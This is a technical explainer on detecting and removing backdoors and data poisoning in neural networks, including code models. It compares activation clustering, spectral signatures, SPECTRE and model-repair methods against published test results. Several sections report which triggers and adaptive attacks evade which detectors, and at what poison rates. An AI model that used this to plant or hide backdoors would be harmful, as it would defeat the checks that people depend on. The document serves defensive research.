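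The method depends on a good guess of how much data is poisoned, so the Toolbox's defaults are risky. `SpectralSignatureDefense` sets `expected_pp_poison` to 0.33 and `eps_multiplier` to 1.5, which together flag 49.5% of every class, even in a clean dataset. These defaults may suit a demonstration with a third of the data poisoned. Researchers are still adapting the technique to other kinds of data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code, where poisoning 1% of the data was enough for a 100% attack success rate.

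### When the defender has only the model

A company that downloads a trained network usually has no access to its training data. Two 2020 papers with IBM co-authors address this case, one by detecting backdoors and the other by removing them. The researchers published the code separately from the Toolbox.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, start from the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut in the network that leads from any input to the target class. Their first detector needs a few clean images per class. It changes an image x by replacing part of it:

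x̂ = (1 − m)·x + m·δ

The mask m determines which pixels change, and δ contains their new values. For each class k, the detector runs the following steps:

1. It searches for one small change that alters the network's answer for images of all other classes but not for images of class k.
2. For each of those other images, it searches for an individual change that makes the network answer k.
3. It compares the activations that the two changes produce in the same image, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction.
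4. It takes the median similarity, or another quantile, and reports a backdoor with target class k if the value exceeds a threshold.

In a clean network, the shared change and the individual changes work in different ways, and their similarity is mostly near 0. If k is the target class of a backdoor, both searches find the backdoor's shortcut, and the similarity is close to 1.

The researchers trained 85 backdoored and 85 clean networks on photographs and traffic signs, using three network designs. With two to five images per class and a threshold of 0.7, the detector correctly identified 82 of the backdoored networks and 84 of the clean ones. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class that a network will assign to images after unusually small changes, correctly identified 48 and 54, only a little better than chance. This matters to Toolbox users because Neural Cleanse is the library's own remedy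 for a poisoned model.

The second detector needs no real data. It starts from arbitrary images, even random noise, and changes a small part of each to maximize the activations. If the network's score for one class then jumps, that class is the likely target. Investigators can also inspect the change itself, which in a backdoored network often resembles the trigger, though sometimes in a different color or place.

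Wang and colleagues report the second detector's results as AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one. A coin toss scores 0.5. The data-free detector reached 0.99 on ten networks of each kind, and 0.92 on networks with clean-label poison. Both detectors get worse as the poison gets rarer:

| Share of training data poisoned | Attack success rate | AUC with a few images | AUC without data |
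|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 82% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 0.7% | 65% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.5% | 30% | 0.82 | 0.70 |

The weakest backdoors are also the least reliable for the attacker, but one that works 30% of the time could still do real harm if the attacker can keep trying.

Neither detector repairs anything. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, offer a repair that skips detection altogether. It builds on an earlier discovery that a simple curve can connect the weights of two trained networks of the same design, with every point on the curve being a network that performs well. If w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two networks, the curve is

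φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂

The curve gives the first network at t = 0 and the second at t = 1. The defender trains only θ, which controls how the curve bends, so that networks at random points along it perform well on trusted data. The defender then picks a network a short way along the curve, such as at t = 0.1. The trusted data contains no triggers, so nothing in this training preserves the backdoor. A defender with only one suspect network can make the second by fine-tuning the first (training it a little further) on the trusted data.

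In the tests, 10% of the training data was poisoned, and the backdoors worked on at least 98% of triggered images. Before the repair, accuracy on clean images was 85–87% for CIFAR-10 and 92–95% for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table compares the repair with fine-tuning alone. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then the attack success rate.

| Trusted samples | CIFAR-10, curve | CIFAR-10, fine-tuning | SVHN, curve | SVHN, fine-tuning |
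|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 88% / 1.1% | 84% / 1.5% | 96% / 2.5% | 96% / 14% |
| 250 | 77% / 3.3% | 74% / 1.9% | 89% / 4.3% | 89% / 63% |
| 50 | 63% / 2.5% | 46% / 2.8% | 82% / 16% | 76% / 60% |

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning removed the backdoor about as well as the curve did, but the curve gave higher accuracy. On SVHN, the curve mostly removed the backdoor, while fine-tuning often left it working. With 50 samples, the repair is hard to recommend because it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points.

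Choosing t is also partly guesswork. Accuracy is best near the ends of the curve, where the backdoored networks are, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure where the backdoor stops working. Zhao and colleagues found that most networks between t = 0.1 and t = 0.9 resisted the backdoor. They also tested an adaptive attack in which the attacker trains a whole curve of backdoored networks and releases the two ends. The repair still worked, though the attacker in this test could not tamper with the trusted data.

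### Choosing a method

| What the defender has | Method | What else it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data with known sources | Provenance defense | Reliable records of origin, preferably 100–300 trusted samples | About one training run per source; misses backdoors |
| Data and a trusted set | RONI | Nothing else | At least one training run per sample; misses backdoors |
| Data of unknown origin | Activation clustering | Nothing else | One training run, plus at least one to recheck suspect clusters |
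| Data of unknown origin | Spectral signatures | An upper bound on the poison in a class | Two training runs; discards clean samples from every class |
| A model and a few clean images per class | First detector of Wang and colleagues | Access to the model's weights | A search for each class and for each pairing of image and class; no repair |
| A model alone | Second detector of Wang and colleagues | Access to the model's weights | A search for each starting image; no repair |
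| A model and some trusted data | Curve repair of Zhao and colleagues | A second model of the same design, or fine-tuning to make one | Training the curve; loses accuracy when trusted data is scarce |

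## How activation clustering has fared in later tests

In the 2018 tests, poison made up between 9% and about a third of each poisoned class. Later researchers tried larger and smaller shares, subtler triggers and attackers who knew about the defense. Activation clustering can fail when there is too much poison or too little, for different reasons.

### Too much poison for the size cutoff

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, Tamang (2026) put a small bright square on some images in two training sets, CIFAR-10 and a two-class collection of chest X-rays, and gave those images the target class's label. The detector used PCA and k-means, then flagged the smaller cluster of a class if it held no more than 35% of the class. It did not include exclusionary reclassification.

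For this rule, the poisoned share of the class matters more than the poisoned share of the dataset. Let p be the poisoned fraction of the dataset and q the fraction that belonged to the target class before the attack. Relabeling enlarges the class to q + p, so its poisoned share is p/(q + p). For CIFAR-10, q is 10%, and for the X-rays it is 25.8%. The detection and attack success rates below are averages over five training runs.

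| Dataset | Poisoned share of dataset | Poisoned share of class | Detection rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0% | 97.2% |
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 99.5% | 100% |

With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the target class held 5,000 clean and 5,000 poisoned images. Even a perfect split would have produced two clusters, each with 50% of the images, well above the cutoff. Tamang says this explanation fits the data but is unconfirmed, because the test did not examine how k-means had divided the class.

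An earlier experiment makes the explanation more plausible. In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, Tan and Shokri (2019) ran ICA and k-means on German traffic signs after an ordinary backdoor attack had poisoned 46% of the target class. They scored the clusters with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when poisoned and clean samples are perfectly separated and about 0 when the split is random. The clusters scored 0.997, but a 35% cutoff would have discarded that result.

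The 5% test on CIFAR-10 also came close to the 35% cutoff. The class held 7,500 images, so the cutoff was 2,625. If k-means had put all 2,500 poisoned images in one cluster with 126 clean ones, the rule would have let the cluster pass. For a class with q clean images and p poisoned ones, the poisoned share p/(q + p) reaches 35% when p is about 0.54q. That is 5.4% of a dataset with ten equal classes, but only 0.54% of one with a hundred.

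The detector flagged no images in any class, as in most runs on clean data, so its output would not have alerted a user. The poison lowered accuracy on clean images by less than two points. The label counts were a clearer sign, because the target class had 10,000 images and the others about 4,400 each in a dataset that was supposed to be balanced.

A user should therefore check the label counts and how every class was split, including classes that the rule did not flag. The Toolbox's `smaller` rule would flag one half of an evenly split class, but not necessarily the poisoned half. Exclusionary reclassification may not identify the poisoned half either. If the defender removes the clean half, the new network is trained only on target-class images that contain the trigger. It may then fail to recognize the clean images, and the method could mistake them for poison. Someone has to inspect samples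 from both clusters.

Spectral signatures failed in the same 10% test. The method ranked a random poisoned image above a random clean one 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Tamang does not explain this result, but it may follow from the method's formula, which scores samples by their distance from the class mean. When the poisoned and clean groups are equally large, the mean lies halfway between them, so neither stands out. Combining spectral signatures with activation clustering did not help. In one X-ray run, clustering alone made no errors, but requiring both detectors to agree lowered the detection rate from 100% to 62%.

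### False alarms that come and go

Tamang also ran the detector on clean data. It flagged none of the X-rays. In five runs on CIFAR-10, it flagged 1,731 of the 50,000 images (3.5%) in one run, 1,499 (3.0%) in another, and none in the other three. The runs differed only in their random seed, and Tamang has no confirmed explanation for the results.

The false alarms in each total may have come from a single class. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images, so 1,731 and 1,499 would be 34.6% and 30.0% of one class, both just under the cutoff. If so, a user who deleted the flagged images would lose about a third of that class, which is much worse than "3%" sounds. This would also fit the 2018 results, in which the smaller cluster in two clean classes held only 30% of the images.

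A cluster that reappears each time the network is retrained with another seed deserves a closer look. One that disappears may have been a false alarm, but activation clustering can also catch rare poison in one run and miss it in the next.

### Too little poison for k-means

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, tested the method with much less poisoned data. They poisoned 150 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, about 3% of the target class, using six existing attacks. Their version of activation clustering also removed any cluster that held less than 35% of its class. For comparison, they ran SPECTRE, a 2021 refinement of spectral signatures whose estimate of the clean data's spread is less sensitive to outliers.

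| Type of attack | Detected by clustering | Attack success, before → after clustering and retraining | Detected by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 100% | 99.9% → 1.1% | 100% |
| Faint image blended over the picture | 0% | 89.0% → 87.8% | 96.4% |
| Trigger tailored to each image (ISSBA) | 0% | 95.3% → 95.3% | 100% |
| Trigger tailored to each image (Dynamic) | 30.6% | 97.5% → 69.7% | 99.8% |
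| Clean-label | 33.3% | 93.6% → 62.2% | 100% |
| Trigger that works on one source class | 33.1% | 96.5% → 65.2% | 100% |

Each figure is an average of three runs. The three detection rates near a third are consistent with one run in each case catching nearly all the poison and the other two catching none. The attack success rates after retraining also fit this pattern.

SPECTRE's results show that the activations contained enough information to find the poison. Activation clustering must have missed it because k-means grouped the poisoned images with many clean ones. If k-means had put the 150 poisoned images in their own cluster, that cluster would have been far below the 35% size cutoff and would have been flagged.

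A rough calculation shows why this happens. K-means looks for the split that most reduces the squared distances between samples and their cluster's center. Let s be the poisoned share of the class, d the distance between the average poisoned and the average clean activations, and σ the standard deviation of the clean activations in the direction where they vary most. Splitting off the poison reduces the average squared distance by about s(1 − s)d². If the clean activations follow a bell curve, cutting them in half reduces it by about 0.64σ². K-means therefore prefers to isolate the poison only if

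d > 0.8σ / √(s(1 − s))

With 10% poison, d must exceed about 2.7σ, and with 3% it must exceed about 4.7σ. A fixed patch may leave a strong enough signal to meet these thresholds, but a subtler trigger may not.

Exclusionary reclassification would probably not have detected the poison in these runs. Suppose the suspect cluster contains 2,000 clean images and 150 poisoned ones. The new network assigns most of the clean images to their given label, so the cluster's score is far above 1 and the method accepts the whole cluster as clean, including the poisoned images.

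Detection was easier when more images were poisoned. With 300 poisoned images, activation clustering caught 85% of them in the blended attack and 96% in the Dynamic attack, but still none in the ISSBA attack. In the blended attack, it also wrongly flagged 16% of the clean images, or about 8,000.

SPECTRE had an advantage in this comparison because Qi and colleagues set the number of samples it removed according to the true amount of poison, which a real defender would have to guess. Even with this advantage, SPECTRE did not always do better. On German traffic signs with 0.3% poison, it caught none of the blended or Dynamic images, while activation clustering caught 85% of the blended images and 76% of the Dynamic ones. On a set of larger photographs, SPECTRE caught all the poison from a blended trigger and from a fixed patch, and activation clustering caught none, even though the patch was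 on about 9% of the target class.

A backdoor can survive even when most of the poison is removed, so anyone relying on any of these methods should also retrain the network and test it. In the CIFAR-10 tests with the source-specific trigger, ordinary spectral signatures removed 63% of the poison, but the backdoor still worked 96% of the time after retraining. Tamang's detection rate of 92% at 1% poison would leave about 42 of the 500 poisoned images in the dataset. That may still be enough for a backdoor, since Qi and colleagues needed only 50 blended images to plant one that worked 70% of the time. Tamang did not retrain the networks after filtering.

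### Backdoors in models of program code

In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), Yang, Xu and colleagues tried the method on models that summarize a piece of code or suggest a name for it. They compared three kinds of trigger: a fixed snippet of code that does nothing, snippets that vary from program to program, and changes to variable names.

Activation clustering could not separate the poison well for any of the triggers. Spectral signatures caught 95% of the fixed snippets in the summary task and 89% in the naming task, so at least these triggers left a detectable trace. One possible reason is that activation clustering looks for poison within a class, while these models produce text and have no fixed classes.

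Yang and colleagues also hired three people to look for poisoned examples. These reviewers found all or most of the snippets, but only about 4% of the programs with changed variable names. Reading a sample of the data is a reasonable check for crude triggers but a poor one for subtle ones.

### Attackers who know the defense

Chen and colleagues had expected evasion to be hard for an attacker who controlled neither the network's design nor its training.

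Tan and Shokri gave their attacker control of training, which is outside IBM's threat model. After filtering and retraining, the adaptive backdoors still worked on 74% to 96% of triggered images, compared with at most 1.9% for ordinary attacks. The researchers had removed whichever cluster contained the higher share of poison, so a better rule for choosing the cluster would not have helped. But the activations came from a network the attacker had trained. A defender who has the data can train a new network for the clustering instead, as the original procedure requires.

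Other researchers tested activation clustering against attackers who could alter only the training data, as IBM had assumed. Tang, Wang and colleagues found in *Demon in the Variant* (2019) that silhouette scores no longer distinguished the poisoned class from clean ones when the backdoor worked on only one source class. Qi and colleagues later found that this kind of poison still stood out in networks trained with ordinary data augmentation (random flips and crops), and SPECTRE caught all of it.

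Qi and colleagues then tested two adaptive attacks of their own. Activation clustering caught none of the poison on three image datasets, and on CIFAR-10 the backdoors still worked 76% and 97.5% of the time after filtering. Making the attacks adaptive made little difference on CIFAR-10 and the larger photographs, where activation clustering had also caught none of the poison from the closest non-adaptive attacks. It made a big difference on German traffic signs, where activation clustering had caught 85% of the ordinary blended images and 98% of those with an ordinary patch. SPECTRE's detection rate fell the most on CIFAR-10, from about 95% to 7% for one attack and to zero for the other.

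These results contradict what Chen and colleagues expected. Alternatives to filtering also have drawbacks. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, neural attention distillation, a repair method that uses trusted images, reduced the two adaptive attacks' success rates to 9.5% and 19.5%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images by about ten percentage points, to 81%.

### Unusual samples that look like poison

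A false alarm does more harm when the deleted samples have something in common. If a filter removes most of the photographs of a rare dog breed, a model trained on the remaining data may get worse at recognizing that breed while its overall accuracy barely changes. Activation clustering is especially prone to this problem because it removes whole groups of similar samples.

Baracaldo, Eykholt and colleagues (2022) compared several defenses in *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias* and found that many improved protection against poisoning but reduced fairness between subgroups. They recommend measuring this effect when testing defenses. In the 2023 version, they describe their measure as an adaptation of an existing fairness metric.

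Armory's *Poisoning* (2022), part of the documentation for a software package that tests defenses, explains how such measures can work. A separate, already trained model produces activations for all the data. Armory uses their silhouette scores to divide each class C into typical samples, C₁, and unusual ones, C₂. If f counts the samples that a filter removes, the filter's bias is

f(C₁)/|C₁| − f(C₂)/|C₂|

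In a hypothetical class of 800 typical and 200 unusual images, a filter that removes 40 typical images and 60 unusual ones has a bias of 5% − 30%, or −25 percentage points. A bias of zero would mean that the filter removes the same share of each group. Armory measures the retrained model's bias by applying the same formula to the samples that the model classifies correctly.

A third measure compares how the false alarms and the clean data are distributed across classes. Armory's documentation gives its range as 0 to 1, with 1 for identical distributions, but the printed formula, e^KL, can never be less than 1 because KL, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is never negative. The formula e^(-KL) would fit the stated range. It would give a score of 0.1 if all the false alarms came from one of ten equally sized classes, as Tamang's may have done.

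Better filters may not fully solve the problem. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) finds that poisoning defenses pick out samples by signs similar to those used by methods meant to improve a model's results for minority groups. The defenses remove those samples, while the other methods give them more weight. In one example, group robustness, a measure of how well a model serves such groups, was 55% when the minority samples stayed in the training data and 41% when a defense removed them along with the poison. Combining the two kinds of method did not resolve the conflict.

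Exclusionary reclassification offers only partial protection because a group of clean samples that looks very different from the rest of its class could fail the test. The defender would then treat the group as poison and delete or relabel it. After retraining, the defender should compare the old and new models' accuracy on samples from outside the training set that resemble the deleted ones.
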